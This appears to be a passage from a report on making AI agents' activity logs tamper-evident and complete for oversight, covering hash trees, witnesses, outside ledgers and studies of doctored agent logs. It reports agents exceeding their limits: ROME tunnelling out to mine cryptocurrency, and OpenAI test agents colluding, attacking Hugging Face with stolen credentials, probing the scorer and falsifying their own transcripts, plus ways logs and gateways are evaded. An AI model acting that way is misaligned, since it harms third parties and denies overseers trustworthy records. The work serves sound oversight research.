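Suppose an inspector has the root and wants to know whether the log contains the $900 order, *e*₃. The operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, D and AB. The inspector computes C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the root the inspector already has, the order was in the log when the operator computed that root. An operator that had since changed the price would need to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which nobody knows how to do.

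Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compared a proof of about 800 megabytes from a hash chain with one of 3 kilobytes from their tree.

A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that the operator has only appended entries to a log. When the log had three entries, its root was H(1 ‖ AB ‖ C). After the fourth, it was H(1 ‖ AB ‖ CD). The operator supplies AB, C and D, and the inspector uses them to compute both roots. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had altered *e*₂ in between, AB would have changed, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. The proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log that now has *n* entries, or 21 for a log of 1,048,576.

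An inclusion proof also reveals little about the other entries, which helps an operator who wants to show a foreign inspector only part of the log. But it can't show that an entry is missing, so an inspector who suspects an unreported purchase normally has to read the whole log.

Crosby and Wallach reduce that work by attaching attributes to the tree's nodes, such as the highest price anywhere below each node. An inspector looking for orders above $800 could then skip every branch with a lower maximum and still be sure of seeing every such order in the log. The same technique lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This would matter if an agreement set different retention periods for purchases and routine file changes.

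### Checkpoints and witnesses

A tree by itself is no harder to rewrite than a chain. The operator can change an entry, recompute the tree and present the new root as the original, so someone else has to keep a copy of the old root for the change to be detected.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addressed this problem for documents whose date might matter later, such as research notes. It proposed sending a document's hash to a service, which links it with the hashes of other people's documents. The scheme aimed to prevent false dates even if the service colluded with a customer, but cryptographers later found that the two could backdate a document together in one version of the scheme. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the idea since 1995 and prints its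 current hash in the New York Times. To change past records undetected, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

A modern log uses checkpoints. Each one contains the number of entries, the root and the time, with the operator's signature. A witness, an outside party that countersigns checkpoints, would handle each new one as follows:

1. The operator sends the checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last one the witness signed.
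2. The witness checks the signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness signs the checkpoint, records when it arrived and keeps a copy.
4. If the proof fails, the witness refuses to sign and keeps the operator's signed checkpoint as evidence.

The witness never sees the entries, so its signature is no evidence that they are true. The witness also can't restore the entries if the operator destroys the log. The checkpoints would then prove only that a log of a certain size once existed. To guard against this loss, an agreement could require the operator to leave an encrypted copy with an outside party.

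The operator can still change anything written since the last checkpoint. If it sends checkpoints at midnight, it has ten hours to remove a $900 order placed at 2 p.m. If it sends one every minute, it has at most a minute. At that rate, a witness would receive under 1.5 megabytes a day for a log of a million entries, because a checkpoint and its proof take less than a kilobyte. The interval between checkpoints should be shorter than the deadline for reporting an acquisition. Otherwise the operator could wait to see whether a report had gone out on time and then change the log.

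Checkpoints also help expose backdated permissions. If the authorization server logs every grant, a grant dated Monday should be in Monday's checkpoints. If it first appears on Friday, a slow server might be the cause, but an inspector shouldn't accept it as permission for Wednesday's purchases. The time in an entry comes from the operator's clock, while the checkpoint gives the latest time the entry could have been written.

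### Showing different logs to different readers

An operator can defeat these checks by keeping two logs. For example, it could show its own government a log that includes the $900 order and show a foreign inspector one that omits it. Both logs have valid signatures, and the operator can supply inclusion and consistency proofs for each. This is called a split view, and neither reader can detect it alone.

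Readers can detect that the operator has shown them different versions of the log by comparing checkpoints. Two checkpoints with the same number of entries and different roots prove misconduct, since the operator signed both. If the numbers of entries differ, the readers can demand a consistency proof from the smaller log to the larger one, which the operator won't be able to produce. Crosby and Wallach therefore want anyone who submits an event to pass the resulting checkpoint on to auditors at once, and the auditors to exchange the checkpoints they receive. Alternatively, the operator can publish each checkpoint in a place where everyone will see the same one.

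Witnesses can compare checkpoints in advance if a checkpoint counts only when at least *k* of *n* witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2*k* signatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never would, because it requires a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it signed. With five witnesses, a split view needs three dishonest witnesses if the threshold is four, but only one if the threshold is three. However, with a threshold of four, no new checkpoint can count if two witnesses are offline. Choosing witnesses that rival states would both trust is a harder problem.

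The agreement also has to fix the log's name and public key in advance, because an operator that could register a second log under another name would get genuine signatures on both.

### Certificate Transparency

These methods already work on a very large scale for the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. A certificate authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the site's owner can notice one they never requested.

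In the version Laurie and colleagues describe, an authority submits a certificate and the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. Anyone who sees the promise can ask for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one after the deadline, the promise is evidence against the operator. Chrome and other major browsers reject public certificates that lack such promises, so authorities have a strong reason to log what they issue.

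An agent's log could use the same kind of promise. A cloud provider might refuse any order that arrived without a signed promise to log it, and the operator would then have trouble leaving the order out of the log. The rule still wouldn't cover anything the agent acquired without a seller, such as a copied password.

Certificate logs depend on people watching for bad certificates, and millions of site owners have an interest in doing so. An agent's log would also lack this advantage, because it would be mostly private. A halt inspector might be its first outside reader.

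Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can still create a split view by showing different versions of the log to different clients, and conclude that each log must be treated as a trusted third party. Their specification does not cover how clients could compare checkpoints. Asking for promises from several logs reduces the risk, since an authority would then have to collude with more than one log operator.

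### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these parts in a prototype for AI agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight groups of fields:

- the action the model proposed, with its arguments
- the rules that the software checked, and the verdict
- any human approval, including the prompt the person saw
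- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier outputs that the agent used
- the versions of the software
- the agent that delegated the task, and the authority it passed on

The recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it. The omission matters little for a trigger based on permission and disclosure.

The recorder encodes each entry in a fixed format and adds it to a hash chain. It groups every 100 entries into a Merkle tree and hashes the tree's root, *M*ₜ, with the previous running hash to get a new one, *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁). It then prepares a transaction to store *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules.

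Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two, and measured how often each layer detected the change.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | With outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
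| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. The bottom row, in which an operator rewrites its log and recomputes every hash, matters most for a halt inquiry. The rewritten log is in effect a second valid version, and only the root stored outside exposed it. The 100% figures follow more from the mathematics than from the experiment, and they don't cover entries that the recorder never received.

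Protecting the log added little computing time. With every layer switched on, recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per entry, or about 51 megabytes for 100,000 entries. Roughly one entry in 100 took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a tree and signing the transaction. These figures come from synthetic workloads on one computer, although a replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed a similar pattern. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action against rules before signing the record. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so neither delay is much of a reason to keep an unprotected log.

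Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one test, a text search for a rule check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. Plain text search is a weak baseline, but a halt inspector with a million entries would face the same problem of irrelevant matches.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a public blockchain works without the parties agreeing beforehand on whom to trust with the checkpoints. Two companies whose agents meet by chance might have no witness they both trust, but either could later check a root on a public ledger. The researchers concede that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping service, but they did not test either against their own system.

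States that sign an agreement with a halt trigger can name witnesses in the same text, so this advantage largely disappears. A blockchain also requires prior agreement, because an inspector has to know which account on the ledger belongs to the developer's recorder. Otherwise, the developer could anchor two versions of its log from two accounts.

| | Independent witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
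| To agree in advance | The log's key, the witnesses and their keys | The ledger and the recorder's account |
| If a checkpoint is late | A witness can raise the alarm | Nobody notices unless someone is watching |
| If the outside parties fail | Copies survive only where witnesses kept them | Many computers hold copies |
| Cost for 100,000 entries | The cost of running the witnesses | About $2.30 on a cheaper network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself |

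The prices are projections from a test network and assume one checkpoint per 100 entries and an Ethereum price of $2,500. Anchoring on the cheaper network would be a reasonable backup in case several witnesses lost their records or signed whatever the developer sent them. But it would be a poor replacement for witnesses, because somebody still has to watch for a developer that delays its checkpoints while it decides what to record.

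If the recorder anchors a checkpoint to a public ledger after every 100 entries, the timing also reveals when the agent is busy. Sending checkpoints at fixed times, even when nothing has happened, hides the level of activity and makes a missing checkpoint obvious. The same schedule would suit checkpoints sent to witnesses.

### The IETF's audit session

No common standard yet covers these logs for agents. In May 2026, Kuehlewind asked the IETF for a session on the subject. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that existing logs don't connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting action when several organizations are involved. The IETF scheduled a preliminary 90-minute session for its November meeting in San Francisco to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. The session's rules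 excluded presentations of proposed solutions. One of the three scheduled use cases was an enterprise agent that sets up cloud resources, similar to the budget example.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes what such a group might build. The user's software, the agent and the outside service would each write their own records, linked by a shared reference. The records would cover conversations and actions, as well as each delegation and change in permissions, so an auditor could reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. Important records would go to a transparency log, or to several logs that auditors check against one another.

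Their sample action record has the same gap as the IETF draft's minimum. It shows that an agent created a calendar event for a user, but not what the event was. The field names are placeholders, so a working group could still add the action's arguments. The architecture also doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or an operator that colludes with everyone else who keeps records.

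## Finding acquisitions that the log leaves out

Checkpoints and witnesses protect only what the harness writes down. If the fourth sub-agent rents a server and the harness never logs the order, every hash still matches and the witnesses still countersign the incomplete log. Nian and colleagues propose measuring completeness with an action coverage rate, based on which relevant actions appear in the record. An inspector who has only the log can't calculate that rate, because the log doesn't show how many relevant actions the agents took.

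### One log, two possible histories

Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of reading the log can overcome this limit. Their proof compares two possible histories, which they call worlds, that would leave identical logs.

In the budget example, the $14,000 of logged purchases is consistent with rule T-1. The developer's claim is true if the agents bought only what the log shows, but false if the fourth sub-agent also rented a $900 server on Wednesday night and nobody permitted, reported or logged it. The log, including every hash, would be the same in either case.

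This log is the same in both worlds, so an inspector who applies a fixed rule to it must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there is a hidden server, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there isn't one, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable". Signatures and outside checkpoints of the log don't help, because they are also the same in both.

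An inspector could tell the two worlds apart using a cloud bill that listed the $900 order. But bills from one provider can't support the claim if the agents could have bought a server from another. Zhao and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever a violation could have happened without changing the independent records that the inspector reads.

By contrast, one proven breach is enough to contradict a claim. Proving a breach under T-1 would require complete records of grants and incoming reports, both kept outside the developer's control, with nothing in either that covers the purchase. In practice, a developer would quickly produce any report that cleared it, so its failure to do so would be strong evidence, though not proof, that no such report existed.

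### What the proof assumes

The proof treats the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party. This party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. Independent writers record accurately whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

Some of these assumptions hold better than others in a halt inquiry. A developer would seldom gain by inventing an acquisition, but it could gain by inventing a report to the operator or a log entry saying that an agent had shut down a server. Cloud bills contain mistakes. An agent using an engineer's login can create an approval the engineer never gave.

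In Zhao and colleagues' email example, the independent writers are a mail gateway and an authorization server run by other teams in the same firm. A foreign state would have little reason to treat two departments of one company as independent, and it might also distrust a bank or utility that answers to the developer's government.

Dropping any of these assumptions makes the inspector's job harder, because more histories would then fit the same records. Supporting a claim therefore requires records from independent writers, but these may not be enough, since the agents must also have had no way to act without leaving a trace in those records.

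### A hash chain on false records

The proof doesn't show how often real logs leave things out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this for coding agents, starting with the source code of 16 frameworks for running agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen didn't keep even that.

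The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding tool, and made Aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs Aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Anyone who knows how hash chains work could have predicted this, but a developer could still truthfully call such a log tamper-evident.

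They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested another, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked calls the model had made.

SWE-agent had refused those calls, so the gaps hid attempted actions but no completed ones. Some attempts could still matter, such as a request for three servers at once. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

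### Careful readers and an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues tested whether an expert or another AI model could spot a doctored log by reading it closely. They removed, rewrote or added one piece in each of 115 records, using only changes that a strong AI model couldn't reliably pick out with the original beside the copy. Readers then judged one record at a time. The last row of the table describes an automatic comparison with a separate ledger, which the researchers tested on a later set of runs.

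| Method | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with an outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Gemini caught the most alterations of any reader, but an inspector who relied on it would falsely accuse two in five honest developers. Omissions were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether Aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse than chance, rejecting 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

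Software outside the harness keeps the ledger, which records all traffic between the harness and the model, every program that starts, and every file that changes. A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record, treating events that appear only in the ledger as omissions and entries that appear only in the harness's record as fabrications or rewrites.

The researchers fixed the rules for this comparison before the 84 runs, which makes the absence of false alarms more convincing. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and only one false alarm remained after the researchers added exceptions.

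An AI model that knew the rules and had the ledger made 100 attempts, in two rounds of 50, to get a fabrication past the check. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record got past the original check. A stricter version, which allowed each ledger entry to support only one piece of the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. An inspector comparing purchases with bills needs the same restriction, or a developer could use one genuine order to account for two servers.

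In another experiment, the harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before the model or the log received it, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the false result. The ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. For a purchase, the inspector would similarly need the provider's record of what it delivered, as well as a copy of what the model requested.

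The study used 14 coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes each. None tested whether a ledger could catch an agent that rented servers, opened accounts or split a budget among sub-agents over several days. The researchers treated the harness as the dishonest party and assumed that the operator running the ledger was honest, but in a halt inquiry the operator is under suspicion.

Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly. That check works when a customer runs another company's model, but an AI company running its own model is both provider and operator, so its copies would not be independent evidence.

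### Logs that lose entries by accident

An omission may also be accidental. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how many records a log lost when several programs wrote to it at the same time. The loss was 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Making the programs take turns and confirm each write to disk stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning.

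The four sub-agents worked one after another, so a fault like this is much less likely to explain the unexplained $3,000. If they had shared a log and worked at the same time, the fault could have accounted for that amount, which is about 18% of the $17,000 that the providers billed.

A harness can make accidental losses visible by numbering each request before sending it. If the log jumps from 211 to 213, the inspector knows that request 212 is missing. Numbering doesn't expose deliberate omissions, because a harness designed to hide an order could send it without a number.

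### A second writer for each kind of acquisition

A second writer is a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Zhao and colleagues want standards bodies to ask each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. No single organization could do this for everything an agent might acquire.

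| Acquisition | Second writer | What its record can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | Cloud provider | Each order, its price and the credential used | Orders from other providers |
| Paid services of any kind | Bank or card company | Payments, including those to sellers nobody mentioned | Free trials, cryptocurrency and someone else's card |
| Accounts | Email or software company | When an account opened and from which network address | Accounts at companies the inspector didn't think to ask |
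| Credentials | The service that accepts them | Each sign-in | A copied password that the agent hasn't used yet |
| Connections to outside machines | Network gateway | Destination, time and amount of data | Encrypted contents, and traffic by another route |
| Computing on the developer's own machines | Electricity company, through a power meter | Total power use | Small workloads, and the purpose of any workload |

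An inspector can use the bank's record to check whether the list of cloud providers is complete. If the card statement shows $400 more than the providers' bills, the agents or someone else used the card with a seller that the inspector hasn't contacted. A free account that an agent opened under an invented name would be much harder to find.

Tax collection gives a rough idea of how much a second writer can change behaviour. Americans report wages, which their employers also report, with 99% accuracy, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. For income that other parties report little or not at all, the net misreporting rate is about 55%. Reporting doesn't explain the whole difference, because employers also withhold tax from wages. The IRS, the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher where third parties report income,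 and higher still where they also withhold tax.

Second writers create privacy risks because a bank or gateway could end up with a detailed history of everything an agent does. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For a halt trigger, the retention limit would have to leave enough time for an inquiry.

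### How a firewall exposed ROME

A network gateway's record exposed cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's ROME agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the Alibaba-affiliated team that trained the agent, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs. The researchers then matched the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

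According to the team, the agent connected to an outside machine through a reverse SSH tunnel, which starts inside a protected network and lets the outside machine connect back in. The task prompts included no request for the tunnel or the mining.

The team's logs already contained the relevant tool calls, but the team didn't know where to look until it had the times of the firewall's alerts. A complete log of a huge number of training episodes can be almost as unhelpful as an incomplete one if nobody compares it with anything else.

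The incident also shows that a gateway can establish little about what caused the traffic. In the LessWrong discussion *sfv's shortform*, one commenter suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package, which then opened the tunnel. A reverse tunnel would be much more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud. The team's finding that the agent started the tool calls doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because installing a package is also a tool call.

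A record of which program opened the connection, and which command started that program, could have distinguished the two explanations. The difference would matter for a halt trigger, since a developer shouldn't have to stop training because a criminal hid mining software in a package that its agent installed. The team's account doesn't include the number of episodes or the amount mined. The researchers and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions from Axios, according to its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

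### Refusing an action until its record exists

An operator can make logging a condition of acting instead of looking for missing entries afterwards. In Muruaga's design, every tool call goes through a gateway that the model doesn't control. The gateway first checks that it can reach the evidence store, and refuses the call if it can't. Otherwise, it records the action, the agent, the permission and the decision before passing the call on. In a test where the store was down, the gateway blocked the agent's attempt to act.

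Muruaga concludes that the record is complete, because no action can happen without an entry. This holds only if the gateway is the only route to the outside world and both the gateway and the store are trustworthy. An agent has another route if it finds a cloud password in a file and can reach the provider directly. ROME's tunnel would be another. Once an agent controls a server outside the operator's network, anything it does from that server also avoids the gateway, so one missed acquisition can lead to many more that the log leaves out.

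An operator has to test for other routes, since a design that seems to block them all may miss one. Jing ran 94 prohibited commands against a sandbox, software that confines what an agent can change. The sandbox stopped the agent from writing files outside its workspace. Jing had assumed it would block deletions in the same places, but it blocked them only on the disk volume that held the workspace. One command deleted a decoy file on another volume, and the system reported success and gave no warning.

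In their third set of runs, Dai and colleagues isolated each run in a network whose only exit was the logging software, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Such isolation is practical for a short coding task, but an agent that needs to browse the web, open accounts and rent servers has to reach many outside systems, each of which may give it a way around the logging software.

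If cloud providers refused orders on the operator's account that lacked the gateway's signature, the agent could not place orders there with a stolen password alone. It could still open an account elsewhere.

Requiring a record first also means that if the evidence store fails, every agent that depends on it stops. An operator with urgent work might be tempted to switch the requirement off during an outage. The gateway should therefore report any change in its settings to an outside witness. Otherwise, a developer could turn logging off for an hour and describe the gap as a technical fault.

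### Balancing the $17,000

With records from second writers, the inspector can treat the budget example as a balance. The providers billed $17,000 and the harness logged $14,000, which leaves $3,000 to explain. Suppose the providers now supply itemized bills showing when each order arrived and which credential the buyer used. The inspector matches the bills with the log by order number and gets this result:

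| Item on the bills | Amount | In the log? | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders by the four sub-agents | $14,000 | Yes | All consistent with T-1 |
| Sales tax of 8% on those orders | $1,120 | No | Not a separate purchase |
| Four servers that ran 40 hours too long at $3 an hour | $480 | No | The agents kept servers they already had |
| Two orders under an engineer's login | $500 | No | Unresolved until someone shows who placed them |
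| One order under the fourth sub-agent's credential, late on Wednesday | $900 | No | Neither permitted nor reported in time |

The amounts are invented, but it is realistic for a single gap to have several causes. More than half of the $3,000 has an innocent explanation. The $900 order contradicts the claim unless someone stole the sub-agent's credential. Without that order, the $500 would make the claim undecidable.

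The inspector has to match individual orders to lines on the bills, because the totals can agree by coincidence or design. If a provider had refunded a logged $900 order that week, the refund would have offset the hidden purchase. A developer that knew the bills came to $17,000 could also break the assumption that the audited party never invents actions, by adding $3,000 of invented purchases to the log before the next checkpoint. The totals would then agree, but the invented orders would have no matching lines on the bills.

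Late bills can also create false gaps, so the inspector should wait until all bills for the period have arrived. The parties should agree in advance whether the $10,000 budget includes tax.

### What nuclear accounting tolerates

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades. They calculate material unaccounted for, which the European Nuclear Society's *material unaccounted for* defines as the difference between the real inventory and the account books:

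material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

Safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) call for stating how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a set period, and the limits of accuracy of that figure. Seals and cameras supplement the accounts, much as a network gateway supplements an agent's log. The agency doesn't have to find out who took the material or whether they wanted it for a weapon. A halt inspector has a harder job, because the verdict depends on whether an agent or a person placed the order.

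Measurement error matters most at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

Money is easier to account for than plutonium because bills list exact amounts and someone can look up the cause of every charge. A halt inquiry therefore shouldn't write off unexplained orders as measurement error. But the claim's $100 minimum allows a similar margin for unexplained orders, unless the inspector adds up small orders before applying it.

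Computing on the developer's own machines is more like plutonium, because it produces no bill and an inspector may have to estimate it from power use. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and the inspector can predict its power use from the reported work to within 1%, or 1 megawatt. A server with eight AI chips might draw 10 kilowatts, a hundredth of that uncertainty.

Watching for longer helps if the errors are random. Let σ be the typical error in one week and *d* the hidden power use. After *n* weeks, the hidden use adds up to *nd*, but random errors partly cancel and grow only to about σ√*n*. If the inspector raises the alarm when the unexplained total exceeds three times the typical error, detection requires

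*nd* > 3σ√*n*, or *n* > 9(σ/*d*)²

For 100 hidden servers, *d* equals σ, and the inspector would need about ten weeks. For one hidden server, σ/*d* is 100, and the inspector would need 90,000 weeks, or more than 1,700 years. A meter that always reads 1% too low would make even the 100-server cluster undetectable, because that error would not cancel out over time. Power meters could therefore help find a hidden cluster, but not a single copy of an agent running on one server.

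## What the records showed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The budget example is invented, and the experiments with doctored logs used coding tasks that lasted a few minutes. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI took credentials and access that nobody had given them, and outside investigators had to rely largely on the company's own records to work out what happened. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, as an AI company under a halt inquiry often would.

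The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them left messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they used leaked user credentials, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

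The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers. They were mainly trying to learn how its automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check the records of their runs and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

### Transcripts and messages

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). They also had a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files.

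A different system stored the messages, so the investigators could use them to test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of another six, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it, because some stopped early and others lost sections when an agent's working environment reset.

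The same test had shown a much larger gap ten days earlier. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their sample contained 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the writer for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which they already had. With the transcripts alone, the investigators would have had no good way to tell that most of the attack was missing.

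However, the test would probably miss an agent that broke into something without ever using the board, because OpenAI found the larger set by searching for agents that had used the board, and the investigators checked it against messages from the same board. The result also leaves room for a good deal of unseen activity, since even 1% of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages is about 630. That hardly matters for describing what the group did, but one hidden acquisition could decide a halt inquiry.

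The message store was only a partly independent record. OpenAI ran it, and agents gained administrator access to it on July 13, a week before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that agents had changed much. OpenAI estimated that the part it copied held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the store. Agents also exchanged some files on outside services.

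Another weakness was that any agent could post on the board under any name. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE", part of a leading agent's name, for a phase of a project. After a case of mistaken identity on July 13, agents began signing messages, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages. But nothing outside the board connected a key to a particular run, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

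### Missing times and false entries

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments.

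To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the times on either side. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These tests drew disproportionately on stretches with many clock readings, so errors elsewhere may be larger. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which broadly agreed with the estimates.

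An error of five minutes matters little for a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it could change the verdict if an agent had only a few minutes to report a stolen credential, or if its permission expired at about the time it acted. OpenAI could look up 20 exact times, so better records evidently existed somewhere. An agreement with a halt trigger would have to require developers to keep exact times with the transcripts.

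More seriously, agents had falsified some entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but could not rule them out. Their search also missed at least one case they already knew about, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. They found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries, but the period they investigated ended on July 13, and agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after that.

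OpenAI's technical report seems to disagree, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both accounts could be true if those systems read a different record from the transcripts that the investigators received, but neither report explains the difference. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on August 26. A halt inspector would have to ask which log each statement refers to and get a copy of each.

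Most of the safeguards described so far are meant to stop an operator from falsifying its log. In this case the agents falsified the record of their own actions, and the operator may have been deceived. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries. To catch those entries, OpenAI would have needed a record of what each machine did, written by software that the agents could not reach.

### What Hugging Face's logs added

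Hugging Face discovered the break-in from its own security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The company used the log to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved. It correctly concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it could not tell which model they used.

At that point OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to an outside storage account that the agents had used, which contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on July 20 so that Hugging Face could cancel the credentials.

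Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says a favourite detail is that OpenAI learned of its role by asking for a cancellation that had already happened.

The match between the two companies' records is good evidence because neither company wrote its records to fit the other's. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the attacker did on its systems, and OpenAI's recorded which agents did it and why. A foreign inspector with only Hugging Face's logs would have known that someone's agents had taken credentials, but would not have known whose training to halt.

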